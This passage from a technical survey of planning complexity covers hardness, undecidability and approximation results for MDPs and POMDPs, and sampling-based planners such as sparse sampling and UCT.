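Their own method computes values only at a chosen set of beliefs and keeps at most one vector for each, so the list of vectors stops growing and each step of dynamic programming takes polynomial time. By choosing beliefs the agent could reach, they handled problems with about 1,000 states, sometimes using fewer beliefs than there were states.

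The guarantee for this method is much weaker than its performance. Pineau and colleagues bound the error by

$$\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step, γ is the discount factor, and δ is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest chosen one, adding up the differences in all the probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, the total discounted reward is at most 20. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires δ to be no more than 1/400. With two hidden states, 400 evenly spaced beliefs are enough. With many states, the number required is again exponential.

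The bound still holds if the planner covers only the beliefs the agent can reach. If these lie close together, a small set may be enough, but in other problems there can be exponentially many, spread far apart.

### Approximate answers

The reduction with the hidden clause does not settle whether a planner could quickly find an almost optimal policy. If the formula is false, the agent may lose on only one sequence of coin tosses, and only when the randomly chosen clause is the one that is false. With m clauses and r tosses, the proof guarantees only that the value is at most 1 − 1/(m × 2^r). This bound is 3/4 in the small example with two clauses and one toss, but with 200 clauses and 30 tosses, the gap between true and false formulas may be less than one part in 200 billion. A planner with an additive error of 0.01 could not distinguish true formulas from false ones in that case. Golowich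 and colleagues make this point about the 1987 result, which rules out fast planning only when the permitted error is exponentially small.

In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011, first published in 2001) closed the gap by making false formulas reduce the agent's reward much more.

The method is easiest to follow for an agent with no observations. That game has no coin tosses, so if no assignment makes all m clauses true, the agent fails with probability at least 1/m. Lusena and colleagues chained m² copies of the game together, each with a fresh hidden clause, and gave a reward only for winning all of them. An agent with a satisfying assignment still wins every copy, but if none exists, its chance of doing so is at most (1 − 1/m) to the power m². With ten clauses, chaining lowers that maximum chance from 90%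 to less than 0.003%. A fast planner with even a very loose approximation guarantee could therefore decide whether the formula has a satisfying assignment, which would prove P = NP.

With coin tosses, chaining copies of the original game would not work, because magnifying such a small gap would take exponentially many copies. Lusena and colleagues started instead from a theorem that Adi Shamir proved in 1992 about interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power asks random questions of a prover with unlimited power. The theorem implies that one can translate any problem in PSPACE into a formula game with a wide gap. For any constant c chosen in advance, the agent can win against random coin tosses with probability above 1 − 2^(−c) if the answer is "yes", and it wins with probability below 2^(−c) if the answer is "no".

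Checking only one hidden clause would fail to exploit this gap, because an agent that made most clauses true would usually pass. The new game therefore checks the whole formula. After the agent and the coin set the variables, the agent must restate a variable's value each time that variable appears in a clause. The state is too small to hold all the values, so a dishonest agent could call x true in one clause and false in another. To deter this, the game secretly picks a random variable at the start of each round and makes a random guess at its value. If the guess turns out wrong, the round ends without a reward and the next one begins. If it is right, the state now holds the true value of that variable, and an agent that later contradicts it loses all future rewards.

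An agent that contradicts itself in a round has at least a 1/(2n) chance of being caught in that round, where n is the number of variables, so it can gain from cheating for about 2n rounds on average before it has to stop. Over k rounds, the total expected reward is more than k × (1 − 2^(−c)) if the answer is "yes", and at most k × 2^(−c) + 2n if it is "no".

With 50 variables, c = 10 and 10,000 rounds, these bounds are about 9,990 and 110. The reward in each round is at most 2, so dividing all rewards by 20,000 keeps the total between 0 and 1. The optimal value is then above 0.499 for a "yes" and below 0.006 for a "no". An estimate with an additive error of 0.2 would distinguish the two.

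Lusena and colleagues conclude that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the optimal value of every POMDP to within a fixed fraction only if P = PSPACE. Golowich and colleagues credit the corresponding result for constant additive error to this work, Littman (1994), and Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko (1996). These results rule out such algorithms if P ≠ PSPACE, without relying on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

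Lusena and colleagues also showed that the problem remains for memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. In their construction, the agent sees only the name of a variable, so it has to give that variable the same value in every clause. It gets a high reward if all the clauses are true and a low one otherwise. If a satisfying assignment exists but not every assignment works, only the optimal policies beat the average. Even finding a memoryless policy guaranteed to be at least average is therefore impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP.

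Lusena and colleagues advise developers not to spend time looking for an algorithm that is both fast and guaranteed to be close to optimal on every POMDP. They also say existing algorithms are fast and accurate on many instances. A guarantee may still be possible for a narrower class, such as POMDPs whose observations are informative enough.

### Agents that see different things

Planning becomes harder still when several agents share a reward but each sees only its own signals. The planner chooses all their policies in advance, and each agent then acts on its own history without knowing what the others have seen.

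In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that finite-horizon decentralized planning is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, even if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Since P differs from NEXP, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem. Single-agent planning, by contrast, would have one if P = PSPACE. If NEXP is also larger than EXPTIME, as theorists believe, decentralized planning takes more than exponential time in the worst case.

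The problem is in NEXP because the planner can guess a complete policy for each agent and then evaluate the result. With two possible signals and 20 steps, each policy is a table with about a million entries. Evaluating the policies takes exponential time but requires no further guessing.

The recursion that saves memory for a single agent doesn't work here. A single agent can choose its best action after each history separately, but on a team, one agent's best action depends on the other's, which depends on signals the first agent hasn't seen. The first agent has to choose one action that works well across all the histories the other might have had. Changing its action after one history can therefore change the other agent's best choices after many.

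Bernstein and colleagues used a tiling puzzle to prove that the problem is hard. The input is a set of tile types, rules about which types may be neighbours, and the size of a square board, written in binary. The task is to decide whether the board can be filled without breaking a rule. A board with 2³⁰ squares on each side has about 10¹⁸ squares, yet 60 bits are enough to specify any one of them.

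In the planning problem, two agents each receive the location of a randomly chosen square and name a tile for it. They incur a penalty if they name different tiles for the same square or incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares. Because neither agent knows the other's square, they can be sure of giving consistent answers only if they have agreed beforehand on a tile for every square. They can avoid an expected loss only if a valid tiling exists and both answer from the same one.

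The table of states has to stay small, so it can't hold both locations, which would take about 10³⁶ states. Bernstein and colleagues solved this with a secret check much like the one on the hidden variable. After naming their tiles, the agents have to repeat their locations bit by bit, while the state records whether the two squares are the same or adjacent. From the start, the state also holds one secretly chosen bit of each location. Neither agent knows which of its bits was chosen, and an agent that repeats that bit wrongly incurs a penalty.

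The result holds even if the two agents' signals together always reveal the full state. If the agents could freely share their signals at every step, they could act as one agent in a fully observed MDP, and backward induction would find their best joint policy in polynomial time.

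## Hidden states with no final step: problems no algorithm can solve

With a fixed horizon, a planner eventually finishes because it has only finitely many histories to examine. Many tasks have no fixed horizon, such as a robot with unlimited time to reach a door or a power station with no planned end date. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis left open how hard POMDP planning is for such tasks. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm can solve the problem, a result they first presented in 1999. It applies when the agent has only probabilistic information about the state and its run either is infinite or has no length limit known in advance.

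The theorem holds even if the agent observes nothing. Its plan is then just a list of actions, but without a fixed horizon the list can have any length.

### A plan as a string of symbols

Suppose the corridor robot loses its sensors. It starts in cell 2 and needs the key from cell 1 to open the door in cell 4. Its moves still fail a quarter of the time, and pushing left against the end wall leaves it in cell 1. A plan is now a string of moves such as LLRRRR, which opens the door 69% of the time. The longer string LLLRRRRRR works 95% of the time because it allows for more failed moves. No finite string is certain to work, but adding more moves can bring the probability as close to 1 as one likes.

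A probabilistic finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol and the current state. It accepts the string if it ends in one of its designated accepting states. The blind robot's world is such an automaton. Its symbols are L and R, its states are the robot's possible situations, and its accepting state is the open door. A plan is a string of these symbols, and the probability that it succeeds is the probability that the automaton accepts it.

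The string-existence problem asks whether an automaton accepts any string with probability above a threshold λ. In matrix form, the question is whether some sequence of symbols satisfies

$$\pi^{T} M_1 M_2 \cdots M_m f > \lambda$$

where π lists the starting probabilities, M₁ to M_m are the tables of transition probabilities for the symbols in the string, and f has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state.

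A planner can test strings in order of length and will eventually find one that beats the threshold, if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends unless the planner can compute a length after which it can safely stop. No algorithm can compute such a length for every automaton, because the problem is undecidable.

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) traces the first proof that the problem is undecidable to Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969. Condon and Lipton sketched a later proof in 1989 and present it in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (2005). Their proof shows more directly why planning is affected and also rules out approximate answers.

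### Checking a computation by tossing coins

Condon and Lipton start from a counter machine, a simple computer with a finite program and two counters. At each step it can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or test whether it is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that two counters are enough to carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary counter machine halts.

The idea is to build an automaton that is likely to accept a string only if the string records a halting run of the machine. The record gives the program's state and the two counter values at each step, with a value of 5 written as five identical symbols. The automaton can easily check that the run starts and ends correctly and that each change of program state follows the rules. But it cannot store a counter value to compare it with the next one, because it has finitely many states and the counters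 can grow without limit.

It compares them by tossing coins instead. Suppose it reads i copies of the letter a followed by j copies of b, and it has to judge whether i = j. In Rote's version of the proof, it tosses four coins:

- the first coin twice for each a
- the second coin twice for each b
- the third and fourth coins once each for every letter.

For each coin, the automaton records only whether every toss so far has come up heads. If the first or second coin has landed only heads and neither the third nor the fourth has, the verdict is "different". If the third or fourth has landed only heads and neither the first nor the second has, the verdict is "same". In all other cases, which are by far the most common, there is no verdict.

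If i = j, the automaton tosses every coin the same number of times, so the two verdicts are equally likely. If i = 10 and j = 22, it tosses the first coin 20 times and the third and fourth 32 times each. The first coin has about one chance in a million of a perfect record, and the chance that either the third or fourth has one is at most one in two billion. "Different" is therefore at least 2,048 times as likely as "same". The automaton also tracks the difference between i and j modulo 12, so it detects any difference that is not a multiple of 12. If the difference is a nonzero multiple of 12, "different" is again at least 2,048 times as likely as "same".

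The automaton makes such a comparison for every counter update in the run, allowing for the 1 that the program may have added or subtracted. It labels the run genuine if every comparison gives "same" and fake if every comparison gives "different". These two outcomes are equally likely for a genuine run, but in a fake run at least one comparison is biased, which makes "fake" at least 2,048 times as likely as "genuine".

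Both outcomes are extremely rare, so the string has to repeat the run many times. The automaton accepts as soon as it classifies one copy as genuine, and rejects if it classifies ten as fake first. If the machine halts, a string with enough copies of its run is accepted with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every copy in every string is fake, and the automaton accepts no string with probability above 0.01.

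In the planning version, the agent's actions are the symbols, and its goal is to make the automaton accept. A planner that could estimate the best probability of success to within 0.4 could tell 0.99 from 0.01, and so decide whether any given program halts. No algorithm can decide that, so approximate planning is impossible, just as exact planning is. This holds even with only two actions and fair coin flips as the only source of randomness.

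The number of states in this construction grows with the counter machine's program, but other proofs need very few. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, describes a single automaton with seven states and five symbols for which string existence is undecidable when only the starting probabilities vary. As a planning problem, this is a world with seven hidden states, five actions and fixed, fully known rules. No algorithm can take an arbitrary starting belief and decide whether some plan beats the threshold, although the table of values would have only seven entries if the agent could see the state.

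### What discounting changes

Discounting makes approximation possible again. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The total discounted reward is then at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the part that arrives after the first n steps is at most

$$100 \times 0.99^{n}$$

This falls below 1 at n = 459. A planner that ignores everything after step 459 therefore loses at most 1 out of a possible 100. Reducing the loss to 0.01 takes 917 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, the total can reach 1,000, and keeping the loss to 1% of that takes 4,603 steps.

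The remaining problem is finite-horizon planning with a hidden state, which is PSPACE-complete in general. With two actions and two observations, there are about 10²⁷⁶ histories of 459 steps. The search is now certain to end, though not necessarily in any reasonable time.

Without discounting, a reward of 1 is worth the same whenever it arrives. In the coin-tossing construction, Rote estimates that a halting run of m steps needs about 5 × 4^(m²) copies, or about 8 × 10⁶⁰ for ten steps. A planner that tried every string of up to a trillion symbols would find almost no chance of success, although a long enough string succeeds 99% of the time. Discounting makes the problem solvable by changing which plans count as good. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same distant success would be worth practically nothing, and the planner could correctly ignore it.

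Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, point out that the probability of reaching a goal within k steps approaches the probability of ever reaching it as k grows. For any permitted error, some finite k is therefore enough. But no algorithm can find such a k for every POMDP. If one could, it could search k steps ahead to approximate the probability of ever reaching the goal, which no algorithm can do for every POMDP.

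Long-run average reward is the average reward per step as the run continues forever, so rewards from any finite stretch of steps do not affect it. The automaton construction carries over if the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step after acceptance, because the expected average then equals the acceptance probability. Lusena and colleagues used a reduction from the halting problem to show that this average cannot be approximated even for agents that observe nothing.

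| Objective, with a hidden state | Deciding whether the value exceeds a threshold | Approximating the value |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward over a fixed number of steps | Possible | Possible |
| Discounted reward, endless run | Undecidable | Possible |
| Undiscounted total reward, or the chance of ever reaching a goal | Undecidable | Impossible in general |
| Long-run average reward | Undecidable | Impossible in general |
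| The chance of avoiding bad states forever | Undecidable | Possible |

The discounted row combines two results that are easy to confuse. The cut-off argument gives an algorithm for finding near-optimal solutions to discounted problems. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey first published in 1999, states that finding even these solutions is undecidable, which is too strong. The 2003 paper by Madani and colleagues limits its claim about approximation to undiscounted objectives.

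The exact question remains undecidable because the value can equal the threshold. If the value is above or below the threshold, a sufficiently accurate approximation will eventually show which. If the two are equal, the planner can refine its estimate forever without determining whether a tiny gap remains. These cases don't matter when a small error is acceptable.

Changing the agent's attitude to risk doesn't generally avoid the problem. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that maximises its average reward over a fixed fraction of the worst outcomes. The threshold question is again undecidable for total, average and discounted reward. For discounted reward with a penalty for variance, the exact question is open, but approximation is possible.

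Fijalkow and colleagues note that one undiscounted question is decidable for every POMDP, namely whether some policy reaches the goal with probability exactly 1. The answer depends on which states are possible after each history, not on how likely they are, and there are only finitely many sets of possible states. This result doesn't help with the coin-tossing automaton, which always has some chance of rejecting even a genuine run.

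### Worlds where information is never lost

Approximation can also become possible if observations reveal enough about how the hidden state changes. Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Transitions can still be random, as long as the observation reveals the outcome to an agent that knew the previous state. Once an agent learns the state, it therefore knows it from then on, and the number of states it considers possible never grows.

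The corridor with a hidden key has this property if the robot can see which cell it is in, because the key stays where it is and the robot's new position shows whether its wheels slipped. The blind robot's corridor lacks it, because after a move from cell 2 the robot may be in cell 2 or cell 3 and gets no signal showing which. The tiger problem has the property if the run ends when the agent opens a door, since the tiger doesn't move while the agent listens.

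For this class, Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the highest probability of ever reaching a goal to any chosen accuracy. It builds a tree of possible beliefs and computes lower and upper bounds on that probability. The main obstacle is that the agent may be able to cycle forever among the same sets of possible states, so the bounds may never meet. The algorithm handles two kinds of cycle differently.

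In some cycles, different states produce observations with different probabilities, so an agent that stays long enough can tell the states apart as confidently as needed. In the tiger problem, an agent that starts with even odds reaches odds of more than 1,000 to 1 once it has heard the tiger four more times on one side than on the other. In other cycles, the states are indistinguishable. Observations there don't help the agent work out which state it started in, so only finitely many beliefs can arise and the algorithm can examine the ways out. In a general POMDP, unseen random moves can keep destroying what the agent has learned, and this division into two kinds of cycle no longer works.

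Fijalkow and colleagues have shown that the problem is solvable, but the proven limit on the running time is far too high to guarantee a practical method. The limit is triply exponential, of the form 2^(2^(2^p)), where p is a polynomial in the size of the input. Even when p = 3, this is about 10⁷⁷.

### Worlds that occasionally reveal their state

*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) studies a different condition. A POMDP is revealing if every possible move has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state exactly. The agent may later lose track of the state again.

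Their example is a system with several unreliable sensors, each of which either reports one variable correctly or reports nothing. If the sensors fail independently and each sometimes works, they will sometimes all work at once. Ten sensors that each work half the time give a complete reading about once every 1,024 steps, which is enough to satisfy the definition.

Asadi and colleagues proved that approximating the long-run average reward in revealing POMDPs is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The lower bound applies to every fixed error below 1/2. With rewards between 0 and 1, a planner can always get within 1/2 of the correct value by answering 1/2.

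The algorithm works because revelations limit how long old uncertainty can matter. Asadi and colleagues compare two runs that start from different beliefs in a region where the agent can remain forever. Once a state is revealed in the first run, the agent in the second can wait for a revelation of its own and then head for that state. From there, the agent can follow the same policy in both runs and collect the same rewards. As the runs get longer, the steps before this point affect the average reward less, at a rate the planner can calculate. The planner can therefore work out how long a finite run it needs to examine, which it can't do in a general POMDP.

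The planner then estimates the best long-run average from each state that can be revealed, assuming the agent stays in such a region. It replaces the infinite future with a single gamble that succeeds with probability equal to that average. This turns the original task into a goal-reaching problem, for which an exponential-time approximation algorithm already existed.

For the lower bound, Asadi and colleagues start from the problem of deciding whether an agent with a hidden state can be certain of avoiding unsafe states forever. They modify the world so that every move may reveal the new state or visibly return the agent to the start. Safe steps earn 1, and unsafe states trap the agent with a reward of 0. If a perfectly safe policy exists, the long-run average is 1. If not, the repeated restarts eventually lead the agent into an unsafe state, and the average is 0. Even a crude approximation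 of the average is therefore enough to decide whether a perfectly safe policy exists.

A third condition, for blind agents, is that the world is *ergodic*, meaning that the influence of the starting state fades over time. *Uniform Value and Decidability in Ergodic Blind Stochastic Games* (2024) shows that a planner can approximate the value under this condition, but that determining it exactly remains undecidable.

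### Agents with finite lives and limited memory

No physical agent runs forever. A robot that takes ten actions a second for ten years takes about three billion actions, and the undecidability theorem does not apply to planning over that period because an exhaustive search would eventually finish. However, if the robot has two possible actions at each step and receives no observations, the number of possible plans has about 950 million digits. The practical obstacle for this robot is the amount of computation finite-horizon planning requires, and undecidability adds little to that difficulty.

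The agent does not need to know when it will stop. If it has a fixed probability of breaking down at each step, its future rewards shrink just as they do under discounting. With a one-in-a-million chance per step, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving beyond about 4.6 million steps. A planner maximising the probability of reaching a goal can ignore everything after that and lower that probability by at most 0.01.

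Limiting the agent's memory also makes the problem decidable, even for an endless run. Lusena and colleagues showed that finding a good enough memoryless policy is NP-complete for both discounted and average reward. With 20 observations and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion such policies, and a computer can evaluate each by solving a set of linear equations. Adding one bit of memory, which the agent can rewrite at every step, raises the number to about 10³¹, but any fixed amount of memory allows only finitely many policies, so the search still ends.

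But finding the best policy with one bit of memory doesn't show how much better a policy with more memory would be. When the goal is to reach a target, for any chosen error, some finite amount of memory is enough to come within that error of the best possible value. No algorithm can compute a sufficient amount for every POMDP. If one could, a planner could try every policy of that size and approximate the best possible value, which is known to be impossible in general. A designer can therefore, in principle, find the best controller that fits on a given chip, but has no general method for checking whether a larger chip would allow a much better one.

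## Planning by sampling: cost free of the number of states but exponential in the horizon

Backward induction computes a value for every state, including the many that the agent will never visit. If sixty yes-or-no facts describe the state, that means about 10¹⁸ values for each step. To act, the agent needs only a good action for its current state. It can take that action, see where it ends up, and plan again from there.

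In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Kearns, Mansour and Ng showed that a planner can find a near-optimal action in time that does not depend on the number of states, a result they first presented in 1999. Their planner queries a simulator, called a generative model, instead of using a table of probabilities.

From the current state, the planner tries each of the k actions C times in the simulator, which gives kC next states. From each of these it again tries every action C times, and it continues until the tree of samples is H steps deep. It then works backwards. Every state at the bottom gets the value 0, and a state h steps above the bottom gets the value

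$$\hat V_h(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \hat V_{h-1}(s_i) \Big]$$

where s₁ to s_C are the next states sampled for action a. This is the Bellman equation with an average over C samples in place of the exact average over all next states. At the top of the tree, the planner picks the action with the highest estimate.

When the corridor robot is in cell 3 with the key, moving right is worth exactly 0.75. If C is 4 and every batch of four tries contains three successes and one slip, the planner's estimate is 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 with one step of lookahead, 0.72 with two and 0.744 with three. A batch with two slips would give an estimate of only 0.4 with one step of lookahead, so C has to be large enough to make unlucky batches rare.

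### Why the number of states drops out

In sparse sampling, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on how many next states are possible, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city. The planner needs only the average value of the next states, not the probability of each one. If values lie between 0 and V_max, the chance that an average of C samples is off by more than λ is at most e^(−λ²C/V_max²). With values between 0 and 1, the chance that an average of 1,000 samples is off by more than 0.1 is less than 1 in 20,000, whether there are ten possible next states or 10¹⁸.

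Discounting also shrinks errors as they move up the tree. If the values at one level are off by at most α, sampling adds at most λ and discounting multiplies the total by γ, so the values at the level above are off by at most γ(λ + α). At the top, the error is at most λ/(1 − γ) + γ^H × V_max, where the second term accounts for rewards beyond the bottom of the tree.

All the averages in the tree have to be good at once, and their number grows exponentially with H. But the chance that any one of them is bad falls exponentially with C, so C has to grow only slightly faster than H. To guarantee a policy within ε of the optimum from every state, Kearns and colleagues set

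$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}{4}, \qquad H = \lceil \log_\gamma(\lambda / V_{\max}) \rceil,$$

$$C = \frac{V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\Big(2H \ln\frac{kHV_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2} + \ln\frac{R_{\max}}{\lambda}\Big)$$

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step and V_max is R_max/(1 − γ). The number of states appears nowhere. It still affects the length of a state's name, but sixty bits are enough to name any of 10¹⁸ states.

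In principle the method also works when the state is hidden. The planner can treat each belief as a state, even though there are infinitely many, as long as it can simulate observations and update the belief after each one. This doesn't conflict with the PSPACE-completeness of POMDP planning, because the running time is exponential in the horizon.

### What the guarantee costs

The running time is on the order of (kC)^H. With two actions (k = 2) and ten samples of each (C = 10), a search to depth H = 10 takes about 10¹³ simulator calls, or roughly three hours at a billion calls a second. Doubling the depth squares the number of calls, so a search to depth 20 takes about 10²⁶ calls, or more than three billion years at the same rate.

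Ten samples per action is also far fewer than the formulas require. Suppose there are two actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.8, and the permitted error is 0.5, a tenth of the largest possible total. Then λ is 0.005, H is 31 and C is about 1.1 billion, so the bound on the running time is about 10²⁹⁰. Kearns and colleagues found that sampling less at deeper levels reduces the time to about its square root, still 10¹⁴⁵.

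A planner can instead use the simulator to estimate the whole table. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the best possible rate for this, on the order of

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

calls, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With the same discount factor and error, and ignoring constants, that is 500 calls for each pair of state and action, or 8,000 for the corridor. By this comparison, sparse sampling has the better guarantee only in worlds with more than about 10²⁸⁷ states. A world described by a thousand yes-or-no facts is that large, and so is any world in which positions and speeds vary continuously.

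The planner can save work by merging copies of the same state that appear at the same level of the tree. If the agent can reach only N₀ different states, no level has more than N₀ nodes, so the size of the tree is proportional to N₀ × H. The corridor needs at most eight nodes per level. Sampling therefore needs exponential computation only if the number of reachable states grows exponentially with the depth.

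### One rewarding leaf

Kearns and colleagues also proved that, in general, no planner with only a simulator can avoid computation that grows exponentially with the horizon. Their example is a binary tree of depth H, in which the agent goes left or right at each step and every move succeeds. One randomly placed leaf gives a reward, and everything else gives 0. The keypad with a single working sequence of presses has the same structure.

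The planner learns nothing from querying an inner node, because the reward there is always 0 and we can assume the planner already knows the tree's layout. Querying a leaf reveals only whether the reward is at that leaf, so the chance of finding it within q queries is at most q/2^H. Until the planner finds the reward, it is equally likely to be at any untested leaf, whether on the left or the right, and a wrong first move puts it out of reach.

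Discounting limits how deep such a tree needs to be, because the planner can ignore a reward of 1 at depth H once γ^H falls below ε. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an error ε of 0.01, the tree needs a depth of 458 and has about 10¹³⁸ leaves.

As with the keypad, this lower bound doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption, and it applies only to planners that treat the simulator as a black box. If the simulator's program compares each leaf with a stored address, a planner that can read the program can look up the address.

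Reading the program doesn't always make planning this easy. Suppose a leaf is rewarding if its left and right turns, read as true and false, satisfy a logical formula. A planner that reads the formula then has to solve an NP-complete problem. An efficient algorithm for that problem would let it find a rewarding leaf quickly, but a planner that can only query leaves would still need about 2^H queries.

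Knowing the transition probabilities can also help. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) draws one shared set of next states at each depth instead of a separate batch for every state and action. It evaluates each action using the whole set, giving more weight to the states that the action is likely to reach. The number of samples then grows roughly with the fifth power of the depth, so doubling the depth multiplies it by about 32 instead of squaring it.

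This works only if different actions tend to lead to overlapping sets of states. In the hidden-leaf tree these sets never overlap, because each node has only one parent. The assumption is more plausible for moving objects subject to random disturbances. In a simulated control task with eight state variables, the method took at most 0.7 seconds per decision and did at least as well as two tree-based planners that were each allowed up to a second.

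The running time of sparse sampling still exceeds the lower bound. For a fixed discount factor, the 2^H in the lower bound is a fixed power of 1/ε. With a discount factor of 0.9, the power is about 6.6, so reducing the error tenfold multiplies the number of leaves by about four million. Sparse sampling branches into on the order of 1/ε² samples at each of about log(1/ε) levels, so its running time grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε.

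Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2026, first published in 2019) knew of no algorithm that closes this gap for ordinary rewards. Their *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* reduces the number of samples needed to about 1/ε⁴ by changing the objective to include a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. With the bonus, small changes in the estimates no longer cause abrupt switches between actions, so cruder estimates are enough. Without it, their method needs as many samples as sparse sampling.

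Knowing that the optimal values are linear in given features does not generally help either, as *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) showed.

### Spending samples where they matter

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on hopeless actions as on promising ones. A popular alternative, upper-confidence tree search (UCT), simulates one path at a time. At each node it follows the action with the highest score, which is

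$$\bar X + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln p}{n}}$$

where X̄ is the average reward the action has produced so far, n is how often the planner has tried it, and p is how often the planner has visited the node. The second term is a bonus for actions that the planner has rarely tried.

UCT has worked well in the game of Go, but it can be far worse than exhaustive search. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) demonstrates this with a chain of decisions about whether to leave or continue. In a chain of 25, leaving immediately gives 0.96, leaving one step later gives 0.92, and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end gives 1. Until the planner reaches the end, the rewards it samples favor leaving immediately. It tries continuing again only when the bonus for doing so has grown large enough, and then it faces the same problem at the next decision.

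*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof. Orseau and Munos calculated that a variant of UCT with a larger bonus needs more than 10¹⁰⁰ simulated paths to reach the end of this chain, while an exhaustive search of the tree takes about 34 million steps. Standard UCT has an even worse bound. The search method in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, needs more than 10²⁰⁰ paths for a chain of 20 if its neural network rates both actions equally.

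These figures apply to particular algorithms on a chain designed to mislead them. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that such worst cases do not explain why UCT succeeds in Go with a limited number of simulations.

Changing the bonus gives a better guarantee. According to *Beyond Expected Values* (2026), Shah and colleagues proved that, with a suitable bonus, the error at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) extends their approach to hidden states. The hidden-leaf tree implies that the constant in such a guarantee must still grow exponentially with depth in some worlds.

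Other planners use the gaps in value between the best action and the alternatives. A planner can rule out a much worse action after a few samples, but it needs many to separate two that are almost equally good. *Blazing the trails before beating the path* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2026, first published in 2016) proved that the TrailBlazer algorithm needs only about 1/ε² samples if the gaps along near-optimal policies never become too small. This matches the rate for estimating the average reward of a single fixed policy, and it holds even if each action has infinitely many possible outcomes.

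Jonsson, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity*, tested a different gap-based planner on 200 random MDPs, each with 200 states and five actions. At depth 10, it used a median of 340,000 simulator calls, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁶ for sparse sampling, and its choices were always well within the permitted error. TrailBlazer did not finish there, despite its better guarantee. The experiment shows how wasteful uniform sampling is, but MDPs with 200 states are small enough to solve with a table, so it does not show how well the new planner performs on huge ones.

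The proven bound for this planner still grows by a multiplicative factor with each extra step of depth. In the hidden-leaf tree, the gap at the root is only as large as the discounted reward, and the planner cannot detect the gap until it reaches the leaf.

### Stored values at the bottom of the tree

Kearns and colleagues note that a planner with cached values from earlier experience or computation can use them instead of 0 for the states at the bottom of the tree, and so search less deeply.

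Suppose each stored value is wrong by at most d. One level up, the planner averages these values, and the average is also wrong by at most d. Choosing the highest average doesn't increase this limit, because the maximum of several numbers can't change by more than the numbers themselves. Discounting then multiplies the error by γ. After h levels,

$$\text{error at the root} \le \gamma^{h} d$$

plus the sampling error. The action the planner chooses can be worse than the best one by up to twice the error at the root, since the planner may overestimate the first and underestimate the second.

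With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10. If the planner assigns a value of 0 at the bottom of the search tree, the error d in that value can be as large as 10, and reducing the error at the root to 0.5 takes 29 steps of search. If the planner instead uses stored values accurate to within 1, seven steps are enough, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. With two actions and ten samples of each, this reduces the number of simulator calls from about 5 × 10³⁷ to 1.3 billion. These figures leave out sampling error, which is the same kind of problem in both cases.

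Better stored values can replace a lot of search. Halving d halves the error at the root. Searching deeper to get the same reduction takes between six and seven more steps, and each step multiplies the computation by 20.

The agent plans again at every step, so it can lose a little each time. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, bound the total loss by

$$\frac{2\gamma^{h} d}{1-\gamma^{h}}$$

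if the simulator is accurate and the planner finds the best plan for its h steps. In the example with seven steps and stored values accurate to within 1, the loss is at most about 1.8 out of 10. With only one step of look-ahead, the bound is 18, which guarantees nothing because the agent can't lose more than 10.

An inaccurate simulator adds another error, which can grow with search depth. If the simulator gives the wrong next state 1% of the time, the bound for seven steps doubles to about 3.6. Searching deeper therefore helps only while the stored values contribute more error than the simulator. Sikchi and colleagues found that combining a learned simulator with learned values improved performance on various simulated robot tasks.

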